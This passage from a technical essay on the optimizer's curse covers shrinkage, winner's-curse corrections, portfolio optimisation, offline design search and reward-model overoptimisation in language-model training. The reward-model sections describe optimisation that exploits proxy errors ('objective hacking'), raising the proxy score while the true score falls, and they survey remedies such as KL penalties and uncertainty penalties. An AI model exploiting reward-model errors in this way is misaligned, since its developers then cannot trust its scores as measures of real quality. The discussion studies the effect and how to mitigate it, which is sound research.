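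The difference in noise between the estimates matters. If every option has the same prior and the same size of independent error, shrinkage pulls every estimate towards the same mean by the same proportion, which corrects the forecasts without changing their order. In titotal's simulation with grounded charities only, an estimate of 250 lives became 200, but the top charity stayed the same. Berman and colleagues found a compatible result in simulated experiments, where several corrections improved the forecast but none beat the uncorrected ranking at keeping regret low.

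### When a wrong forecast matters

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision itself. But other decisions may depend on that estimate. Suppose a firm makes 100 separate choices, each between two equally good options, and sets its budget by adding up the estimates for the options it picked. If each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of £1 million, the budget will be about £56 million too high, even though none of the choices was wrong.

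The forecast also matters when doing nothing is an option. If Option A costs 1.8 to carry out, it looks worthwhile at its raw estimate of 2 but not at its shrunk estimate of 1.6. Firms face this problem when they test a new version of a product against the current one, because switching has a cost.

Overestimates can also feed into further estimates. Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method for programs, updates its estimate of an action's value using the highest estimated value among the actions available next. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that this biases the updated estimate upwards, even if every earlier estimate was unbiased. Double Q-learning, a variant by van Hasselt, uses one set of estimates to pick the next action and another to value it. It learned faster in van Hasselt's experiments.

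### Objections to shrinkage

Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked where the prior should come from. Nobody observes the spread of true values directly, and which option ranks best can depend on it. The example above assumes that the true values have a standard deviation of 1, but Option B overtakes Option A if it is above about 2.7. The proof that disappointment averages zero also fails if the prior is wrong.

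When there are many similar options, analysts can estimate the prior from the estimates themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so subtracting the second leaves the first. Tweedie's formula, which *SAGE* (2026) applies to A/B tests (randomised comparisons of rival versions), doesn't even require the prior to be a bell curve:

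shrunk estimate = V + σ² × (slope of ln f at V).

Here f is the density of all the estimates, roughly the outline of their histogram. Above the peak, the slope of f is negative, so the formula lowers high estimates. If f is a bell curve, the formula gives the same result as Smith and Winkler's. But determining f reliably takes many estimates, and is hardest in the tail, where the highest estimate is.

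Estimated priors can also fail badly. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, tested empirical Bayes with a bell-curve prior on estimates of how much growing up in particular neighbourhoods raises children's later incomes. The true effects did not quite follow a bell curve. In simulations based on 50 US commuting zones, the method reduced the overestimation but did not remove it, and its intervals contained the true value from 1% to over 80% of the time, depending on the zone. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, try to limit these errors in A/B tests at Meta by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor. They report less bias and more reliable intervals than existing methods, even when the prior was substantially wrong.

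As titotal points out, errors shared between options reduce the optimiser's curse, so a correction that treats errors as independent shrinks the estimates too much. Modelling the correlations would solve this in principle, but it requires estimating one for every pair of options.

A deeper problem arises when nobody knows which estimates are unreliable. Suppose half of the options have estimates as precise as Option A's and the other half have estimates as noisy as Option B's. Options with an estimate of 2 then have an average true value of 0.85, while those with an estimate of 3 average only 0.81, because such a high estimate very likely came from the noisy half. A higher estimate therefore doesn't always indicate a better option, and applying a single shrinkage weight to all options would not help. *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites work by Denrell and Liu (2012) on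 this effect, which requires large differences in reliability between options.

A prior of this kind does not correct a mistake in the model itself. If every estimate for one type of project leaves out the same cost, all of those estimates will be too high, and their spread will not reveal it. titotal notes that a complicated correction can also introduce new mistakes. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the curse, but instead scrutinises its leading candidates closely. It does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal is not fully convinced that scrutiny is enough, since a charity whose estimate remains more uncertain afterwards keeps its unfair advantage.

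These objections are good reasons to distrust the exact size of a correction, but using the raw estimates also assumes a prior, one with unlimited spread. Under that prior, a charity that saves a billion lives per million dollars is no more surprising than one that saves ten. Almost any prior based on past results will be closer to the truth. When the ranking depends on the prior, as it does for Options A and B, it makes sense to collect more evidence about the noisy option before choosing.

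### Corrections that need no prior

Statisticians can correct the estimate for the option that looks best using only the options' estimates and the size of their errors. Andrews and colleagues illustrate their method with JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for young people who had left high school in the United States. Results were unimpressive at 12 of the 13 sites, but at the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The government then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect on earnings was −$1,135.

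This looks like a clear case of the curse. In simulations based on the trial, Andrews and colleagues found that the estimate for the winning site was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. The standard 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

Their correction starts from the fact that the winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's, since otherwise it would not have won. The estimate therefore follows a bell curve with everything below the runner-up cut off. The method looks for the true value at which the observed estimate would be the median of that truncated curve. The result depends heavily on the winner's lead. Suppose the winner's estimate is 2 and its error has a standard deviation of 1:

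| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate for the winner |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.69 |
| 1.9 | −4.8 |

A clear winner's estimate needs almost no correction. After a near tie, the corrected estimate can be absurdly low, because an option with a very low true value would, in the rare cases where it won, probably have an estimate just above the cut-off. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method that first calculates a wide interval almost certain to contain the winner's true value, then keeps the corrected estimate within it.

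San Jose was a clear winner, and the correction changed its estimate by at most $3. The winner's curse alone therefore cannot explain the failure at the new sites. Andrews and colleagues point to features that the new sites may not have been able to copy, such as close links with local employers. The original report gave no standard errors for individual sites, so Andrews and colleagues estimated them from its other results. Those standard errors would have to be at least 1.72 times as large to change the conclusion. The correction made more difference to the neighbourhood estimates. With the hybrid method, the average predicted gain from moving to the top-ranked areas fell from 12.25 to 10.27 percentile points of adult income, which is still substantial.

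*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives an interval for the winner's true value instead of a single corrected figure. The traditional approach makes the intervals wide enough to cover the true values of all candidates at once, and therefore the winner's. With ten candidates and a 10% risk of error, this means going 2.58 standard deviations either side of each estimate. The paper's "zoom correction" allocates almost none of the permitted error to candidates that are far behind, because they had no real chance of winning. If only two of the ten are serious contenders, the margin falls to about 1.96, and with one runaway winner it approaches the ordinary 1.64. The method works however the errors are correlated, so it avoids one of the objections to shrinkage. Users still need to know how large the errors are likely to be.

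A simpler method is to split the data, choosing the winner with one half and estimating its value with the other. The selection doesn't bias this estimate because it used none of the second half's data, although other biases can remain. But choosing with less data makes the choice worse. In the JOBSTART simulations, choosing with half the data reduced the average effect of the selected site by $514, or more than a quarter. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, instead add a random element to the selection. They report that this selects almost as well as the standard method and gives shorter intervals than existing corrections.

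### When the options are not a list

An investor who divides money among 40 assets has infinitely many options, and their estimated values all come from the same data. A correction based on the runner-up is no use here, because there is always another portfolio almost identical to the winner. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, offer a formula for this situation. It corrects the average cost that a decision would have had on the data used to choose it:

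corrected cost = average cost on the data − (1/n) × average of (gradient × influence).

The gradient is how much the cost of one past case changes when the fitted parameter moves slightly. The influence is how far that case pulled the parameter towards itself. A decision looks better than it is when the same case strongly affects both the decision and its score.

Suppose a shop must choose one stock level, and its cost is the squared gap between that level and demand. The best level on past data is the average demand. With 10 past days and a true variance of 100, the average cost on those days will be about 90, because the level was fitted to them. On new days it will be 110, which is the variance of 100 plus 10 because the average is uncertain. The correction multiplies each day's gradient, 2 × (level − demand), by its influence, (demand − level). This gives −2 times the squared gap, which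 averages −180. Dividing by 10 gives −18, and subtracting that from 90 gives a corrected cost of 108.

The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data, makes the decision using the rest and scores it on the part set aside. With five parts, each decision uses only 80% of the data, so the score is too pessimistic. Setting aside one case at a time largely avoids this, but the optimiser has to run once for every case. The Optimizer's Information Criterion needs only one run. Iyengar and colleagues used it to decide how cautious a portfolio should be, in a test with 40 assets and 100 observations. The uncorrected score was too optimistic and five-part cross-validation was too pessimistic, while the criterion tracked the portfolio's true performance closely enough to identify the best level of caution.

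The formula is approximate, becomes more accurate with more data, and requires a cost that changes smoothly with the fitted parameter. In a linear problem such as choosing a route, the decision jumps from one option to another, so the planner first has to solve a smoothed version of the problem.

### Do optimised portfolios beat equal shares?

The longest-running dispute about how much the curse matters in practice is in investment. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the best balance of average return and risk, given each asset's expected return, its variance and its correlations with the others. Investors have to estimate these inputs from past data. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method's main fault is its tendency to maximise the effects of errors in the inputs. Without constraints, it could do worse than putting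 the same amount in every asset.

Suppose two assets each have a true expected return of 6% a year above cash and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.95. An analyst gets the standard deviations and correlation right but estimates the expected returns above cash at 7% and 5%. The optimiser maximises the ratio of return to risk.

| Portfolio | Share in each asset | Forecast return | True return | Risk (standard deviation) |
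| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised, no constraints | 375% and −275% | 12.5% | 6% | 28.5% |
| Optimised, no negative shares | 100% and 0% | 7% | 6% | 20% |
| Equal shares | 50% and 50% | 6% | 6% | 19.7% |

A negative share means borrowing an asset and selling it. Because the assets are so alike, the 2-point difference in forecast returns looks like an almost safe profit, and the optimiser takes large positions to exploit it. An error of one point in each forecast then becomes a disappointment of 6.5 points, and the investor takes on much more risk for no extra return. Banning negative shares prevents most of the damage. Iyengar and colleagues show more generally that constraints reduce the optimistic bias.

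DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared splitting money equally among assets with 14 optimising methods on seven sets of market data. None of the 14 was consistently better, even though several used shrinkage or constraints to deal with estimation error. For a market like that of the US, they calculated that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

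Mark Kritzman had already dismissed the charge of error maximisation as hype in a 2006 article. Kritzman argued that errors change the portfolio a great deal only when assets are similar, in which case it hardly matters which of them the investor holds. The table supports this when negative shares are banned, since the risk is 20% instead of 19.7%, but not when they are allowed. In a comment on the article, Michaud (2019) observes that its case consists of two example portfolios.

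Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) answered the 2009 study more directly in *In Defense of Optimization*. They blamed the poor results on estimating expected returns from short, recent stretches of data. With longer histories, or even simple but plausible assumptions about returns, their optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, put part of the money into an optimised portfolio and the rest into equal shares. This mixture did better than equal shares alone in most of their tests. It applies shrinkage to the decision instead of the forecast, with equal shares as the typical value.

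## What goes wrong when the optimiser moves beyond the training data?

A model's test error measures its accuracy on cases like those in its training data. An optimiser searches for the case with the best prediction, which may be unlike any of them. Because it selects for favourable predictions whether or not they are accurate, the optimiser itself causes a distribution shift towards cases where the predictions are too favourable and away from cases where they are too unfavourable.

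The optimiser's curse also favours overestimates, but it can arise from random noise alone, and it fades as more data make the estimates precise. The errors of a misspecified model don't fade in this way, and they are often largest where data are scarce. (Higher values are again better in this section.)

### An accurate model that recommends a useless dose

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example with no noise and unlimited data. The outcome of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, reaches a peak, then falls in a straight line to zero at a dose of 1. Suppose the peak has a value of 1 and comes at a dose of 0.98. Past patients received doses spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in a randomised trial. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, whose least-squares slope is

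(average of dose × outcome) / (average of dose²) = 0.33 / 0.333 = 0.99.

| Dose | Predicted outcome | True outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 |

The line has a mean squared error of only about 0.0066 and accounts for 92% of the variation in outcomes. But it keeps rising with dose, so the optimiser chooses a dose of 1. The predicted outcome at that dose is 0.99, but the true outcome is 0. A slightly lower dose would have given an outcome of 1.

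About 96% of the squared error comes from the 2% of doses above the peak. The test error is an average over all the doses in the records, so this small region raises it only slightly. The gap between a policy's predicted and actual benefit is the model's average error over the actions the policy chooses. This policy chooses a single dose, so the gap is the error at that dose, 0.99.

Splitting the data, which removes the bias caused by selecting on noise, does not help here. With unlimited data, a second line fitted to a separate half of the records is identical to the first, so it also predicts 0.99. A more flexible model could fit the drop if it had enough data near the peak. But flexible models need regularisation, which pulls predictions towards zero where data are sparse. Bastani and colleagues show that this can also produce false gains.

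They acknowledge that a treatment is unlikely to go from best to worst within 0.02 of a dose. They needed such a sharp drop because a single dose leaves little room for error, whereas real problems often have many features. Suppose a design has 60 adjustable parameters and the data cover the middle 90% of each one's range. Only 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, of all possible designs are within the covered range on every parameter.

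### Searching for a design with a fixed dataset

Engineers and biologists face this problem when they look for a better protein, material or circuit using only the measured scores of past designs. They usually use offline model-based optimisation, which fits a surrogate model to those scores and then searches for a design with a high predicted score.

If the surrogate is a neural network, the standard search is gradient ascent. It starts from a known design x and repeats the step

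new x = x + η × (gradient of f̂ at x).

Here f̂ is the surrogate, the gradient points in the direction in which its predicted score rises fastest, and η sets the step size. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) explain that this goes wrong because valid designs often occupy a thin region of the space of all possible designs, and the gradient doesn't show where that region ends. If the surrogate overestimates designs just outside the region, a step outside looks like an improvement. There are no data there to correct the surrogate, so the next step may go further out.

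One test was to choose 60 body measurements for a simulated ant-like robot, using records of 25,009 designs. The best recorded design scored 0.565 on the benchmark's scale. Plain gradient ascent proposed 128 new designs, but the best of them scored only 0.293. Plain gradient ascent did improve on the records in another test, which was to find eight-letter DNA sequences that bind strongly to a particular protein. It reached 0.977, compared with 0.439 for the best recorded sequence. There are only 65,536 such sequences, which may have given the search less opportunity to go wrong.

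### Lowering the scores of designs far from the data

Trabucco and colleagues' remedy, the conservative objective model, changes how the surrogate learns. In each round of training, the program takes designs from the data and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. This produces the kind of designs that a later search would find. The program then adjusts the surrogate to minimise

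α × [average f̂ over the search results − average f̂ over the data] + ½ × average of (f̂(x) − y)² over the data.

The last term is ordinary least squares. The bracket lowers the predicted scores of the search results and raises those of the recorded designs, and α sets the strength of this adjustment.

Suppose the surrogate could give every design its own score, independently of all the others. Setting the derivative of this expression to zero, with the search results held fixed, gives

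f̂(x) = y + α × (1 − μ(x)/D(x)),

where μ(x) is the design's share of the search results and D(x) is its share of the data. If α is 0.1, a design that makes up 1% of the data and 5% of the search results loses 0.4 from its score. A design that the search never reaches gains 0.1. The penalty is therefore largest for designs that the search favours but the data hardly contain.

A real surrogate cannot adjust each score separately, and the penalty can improve the decision only if the surrogate is flexible enough to fit a curve. In the dose example, the search always ends at a dose of 1, and the penalty changes the slope of the line from 0.99 to 0.99 − 1.5α. With α at 0.4, the predicted outcome falls to a less inflated 0.39, but the optimiser still chooses a dose of 1. Once α exceeds 0.66, the line slopes downwards and the optimiser chooses a dose of 0, which is equally useless.

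The penalty strength α is also a compromise, because too small a value leaves the overestimates in place and too large a value keeps the search from ever leaving the data. Trabucco and colleagues limit the difference between the two averages in the bracket, so they don't have to set α by hand for each task. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that with a large enough α the search results are on average at least as good as predicted. The later search also takes 50 steps, to stay in the region where the penalty was applied.

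Across seven tasks, the method had an average normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent, and it was the only method to beat the best recorded design on every task. In three of the tasks, including the ones on superconductors and fluorescent proteins, the "true" scores came from another trained model instead of a laboratory. For those tasks, the results show that a design found with one model also scores well on a second, which is weaker evidence than a physical test.

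### What does the surrogate have to get right?

In their review *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call the exploitation of a surrogate's errors "objective hacking". Some remedies, such as the conservative model, change the surrogate. Others add a generative model, which learns what plausible designs look like. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a design given a target score is proportional to its plausibility multiplied by the probability that it reaches the target. An implausible design therefore ranks low even if the surrogate gives it a high score.

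The review also notes that with most of these methods it is hard to know when to stop searching. The predicted score keeps rising during the search, and without new tests nobody can see when the true score begins to fall. Researchers can hold back some recorded designs as a check, but this may take some of the best ones out of the training data. Kim and colleagues conclude that the field needs more realistic benchmarks and better estimates of uncertainty.

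Two papers from 2026 question whether the surrogate should be trained to predict scores accurately at all. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that it mainly needs to rank near-optimal designs above poor ones. Their method compares pairs of designs, mostly one from the top fifth of the data and one from the rest, and penalises the surrogate unless it scores the better design higher by a set margin. On five benchmark tasks, the method's average rank among those compared was 1.6, and the next best method's was 2.6. It scored 0.941 for the ant-like robot.

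Lyu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how often the surrogate ranks a poor design above a near-optimal one. The limit includes the ranking error on the training data, a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, and the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data, which more data of the same kind will not reduce. They conclude that no offline method can avoid over-optimism when the best designs are far from the data. An upper limit can't prove this, because the actual error may be well below it. However, the ranking error did grow with distance in their experiment on a standard test function.

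A model with a low average ranking error can also lead to a poor decision. In the dose example, the straight line ranks a near-optimal dose (one with an outcome of at least 0.95) above a poor one in 98% of such pairs. The other 2% all involve the doses just below 1, and the optimiser picks the top-ranked dose.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes firmer impossibility results by Balkanski and Singer. One concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and easy to minimise when the optimiser can evaluate them freely. A model can learn some classes of these functions, with values between 0 and 1, to good average accuracy from a reasonable number of samples. Yet no method that sees only such samples can guarantee a solution whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum. Almost all of the function is easy to learn, but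 the samples contain too little information about the part that determines where the minimum is.

Qian and colleagues then prove that, for several standard search methods, it is enough for the model to be accurate at the points the search visits. But those points depend on the model, so they aren't known in advance. Qian and colleagues therefore build plausible paths of improvement from the recorded designs and train a model on those. Their method had the best average rank, 3.1 among 25 methods, on five benchmark tasks.

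### Reward models that predict human preferences

Developers of language models use a reward model as a surrogate for human judgement. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from their preferences to score any response. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model, step by step, so that it produces responses with higher scores.

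Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation against a learned reward model goes too far. Human comparisons are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

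Their measure of how far the optimisation had gone is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K. For each response, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the optimised model than under the original, then average over the optimised model's responses. For best-of-n sampling, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of K, they found that the gain in gold score followed

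d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling, and d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. The gain from best-of-n sampling then peaks at d = 2, or about 150 responses, and is a third lower at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

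The optimiser's curse in its simplest form cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The errors must therefore have some other pattern, such as growing larger among unusual responses.

More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the language model directly on preferences.

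### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, meaning the largest divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

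√(the smaller of log M and K).

The law comes from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can do no better than choose the best of about 2pM responses. By the same argument that limits the highest of n noisy estimates, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The gain is also at most σ√(2K), because a policy that stays close to the original cannot concentrate on the best responses. Aouad and colleagues construct cases in which the gain comes within a constant factor of these limits.

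To test the law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, based on 1,000 prompts. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the number of candidates at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold score.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all proxies, the √(log M) curve accounted for 97% to 99% with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0% for the smallest proxy. The experiments therefore show that returns diminish very quickly, but they give weaker evidence for the square root.

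Extra comparisons therefore soon add little to the achievable gain. If the theoretical limit applied exactly and every response were relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise that gain by only about 40%. Doubling it would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget K in proportion to log(pM), where p is the share of responses that are relevant and M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, K is close to ln n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many candidates. If 1% of responses are relevant and there are 300,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is about 8, and setting K to 8 gives roughly 8,000 candidates. But p is an idealised quantity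 that can't be measured directly, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch.

The law also describes the best achievable gain, and a particular reward model may achieve less. In the proof, the ideal proxy gives an average score to any response it has no information about. Optimising against such a proxy eventually stops helping, but it does no harm. A trained neural network can give an unfamiliar response a very high score, so further optimisation can make the results worse. In the experiments, the researchers used the gold model to find the peak, which developers can't do. The researchers have not yet run tests with human preferences or with training of the language model itself.

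### Staying close to the original model

Reinforcement learning usually limits K by maximising the average reward minus β × K, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Under the best policy, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the original model gives an ordinary response 99.9% of the time and a strange one 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 5. With the penalty weight β at 1, the strange response appears about 5% of the time. With β at 0.5, it appears about 75% of the time. The larger penalty prevents most of the harm if the high score is an error, but also most of the benefit if the response is unusually good. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the score and the original probability.

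Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty did not measurably improve the score at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on the training method's settings.

### Lowering scores where the model is uncertain

A more selective approach lowers the score of a response only if the reward model is unsure of it. One way to detect this is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and see whether they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare three rules for combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. They show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula,

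−β × ln(average of e^(−score/β)).

The formula gives the average score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives their average minus their variance divided by 2β.

The variance rule can be far too pessimistic when the scores split into two groups. Suppose eight models score a response 1 and two score it −1, so the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. With β at 1, the rule gives 0.6 − 0.32 = 0.28. With β at 0.1, it gives −2.6, which is lower than any of the ten scores, whereas the exact formula gives −0.84.

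An ensemble takes several times as much computation to train and run as a single model, and it detects only the errors on which its members disagree. For example, if the members all learned from the same comparisons, they may all overrate long answers. Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that the lowest-score rule can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. Small ensembles also measure uncertainty poorly. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. In Trabucco and colleagues' robot test, using the lowest score in an ensemble raised the result from 0.293 to 0.479, still short of the best recorded design.

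In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise unfamiliar responses without needing several reward models. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network's error is larger for unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward score.

In the main experiment, a language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a program selected one. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct at the number of answers that gave the highest accuracy and at 512.

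| Problems | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, although the small network had to learn from similar problems first. On the other two sets, which were unlike the network's training data, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response gave the best results. Using the reward model there made the results worse, and the penalty only partly offset this.

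Part of the gain from familiarity may simply come from selecting answers in the right format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model gave a higher score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it. The strength of the penalty also matters, and tuning it requires some problems with known answers. A more accurate network did not work better, because it reproduced unusual responses too well to flag them.

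### What pessimism gives up

Scoring uncertain options low is known as pessimism. It has a precise justification in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from past records without trying anything new. Write V for an option's estimated value, μ for its true value and Γ for a margin of error wide enough to contain the true value. The pessimistic rule chooses the option with the highest V − Γ. For any other option a,

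μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − Γ(chosen) ≥ V(a) − Γ(a) ≥ μ(a) − 2Γ(a).

The chosen option is therefore worse than option *a* by at most twice *a*'s margin of error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the general version of this guarantee, in which a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Unlike a method that relies on its raw estimates, it doesn't need the data to cover every bad policy too.

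The guarantee is weak for options with little data. Suppose 400 patients have received Treatment A, with an average benefit of 0.6 and a margin of 0.1, and 4 have received Treatment B, with an average of 0.9 and a margin of 1. The pessimistic scores are 0.5 and −0.1, so the rule chooses A. If B's true benefit is 0.9, future patients lose 0.3 on average, and the loss will never show up in the records because nobody else receives B. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

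Some methods go further than lowering a score in proportion to its uncertainty. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), a classic form of pessimism is equivalent to giving the lowest possible reward to every action missing from the data, as if each were known to be terrible. Yu and colleagues similarly object that methods that keep the whole distribution of responses close to the original also reject better responses that are only slightly unusual.

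Pessimism can make every option look unacceptable. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a method that scores each response by its lowest value under any reward function consistent with the data. In one of the paper's examples, both candidate responses score zero, so the method cannot identify a good one. In another, the same principle does find a good response. The outcome depends on which reward functions are consistent with the data.

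Conservatism may also cause problems later in training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained language models on fixed data with different degrees of conservatism, then continued training them against a reward model. Across the three conditions they tested, the more conservative the first stage was, the more the later training exploited the reward model's errors. They attribute this to conservative training producing less varied responses, whose scores differed more across an ensemble of reward models. The perfect rank correlation they report reflects the order of the results, not the size of the differences.

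Caution rules out fewer good decisions when the training data are broader. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of job scheduling, points out that a conservative method trained on narrow data cannot distinguish poor actions from untried ones. In that study, a dataset of randomly generated schedules covered more of the alternatives than a dataset from a single scheduling heuristic, so the method could learn what those alternatives lead to.

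If new tests are possible, seeking out uncertain options can be better than avoiding them. Kim and colleagues explain that a search with a testing budget should favour designs that are both promising and uncertain, because each test replaces a doubtful prediction with a measurement. They suggest becoming cautious only for the final choice, once no more tests are possible. In the treatment example, giving B to another 400 patients in a trial would reduce its margin of error from 1 to about 0.1, which is small enough to detect a real advantage of 0.3 over A.

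## Does predicting an outcome tell you what an action will change?

A forecast describes what will happen, but many decisions depend on what difference an action would make. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg et al., 2015) illustrates this with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, because the umbrella won't change it. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, which they couldn't learn from even a perfect forecast.

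Write a for the action, y for the outcome and π(a, y) for the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂y) × (∂y/∂a).

The first term is the direct benefit of the action, such as staying dry. It depends on the outcome, so estimating it requires a prediction. The second term is the action's effect on the outcome multiplied by the value of that effect, so estimating it requires causal knowledge. The second term is zero for the umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for the rain dance, which is useful only if it brings rain. Choosing a delivery route is like choosing whether to take an umbrella, since one van hardly affects the traffic. Decisions about customers, patients and students usually require an estimate of the causal effect, because the purpose of the action is to change the outcome.

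### Targeting by risk and by effect

Suppose a phone company can afford 1,000 retention offers. It has two equally large groups of customers, each with more than 1,000 people.

| Group | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Customers kept by 1,000 offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 60% | 58% | 20 |
| Low risk | 30% | 15% | 150 |

A company that ranks customers by their predicted risk of leaving will make all its offers to the high-risk group and keep 20 customers. Ranking them by the effect of the offer would keep 150, and making offers at random would keep about 85. The risk predictions are exactly right, so a more accurate risk model would not help. The high-risk customers may be leaving for reasons that a discount can't change, such as a move abroad.

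Risk is a good guide when the action removes the same share of everyone's risk. If the offer cut each customer's risk by a quarter, sending 1,000 offers would keep 150 customers if they went to high-risk customers, or 75 if they went to low-risk ones. But you can't tell from past data on customers who received no offer whether the offer would cut everyone's risk by the same share.

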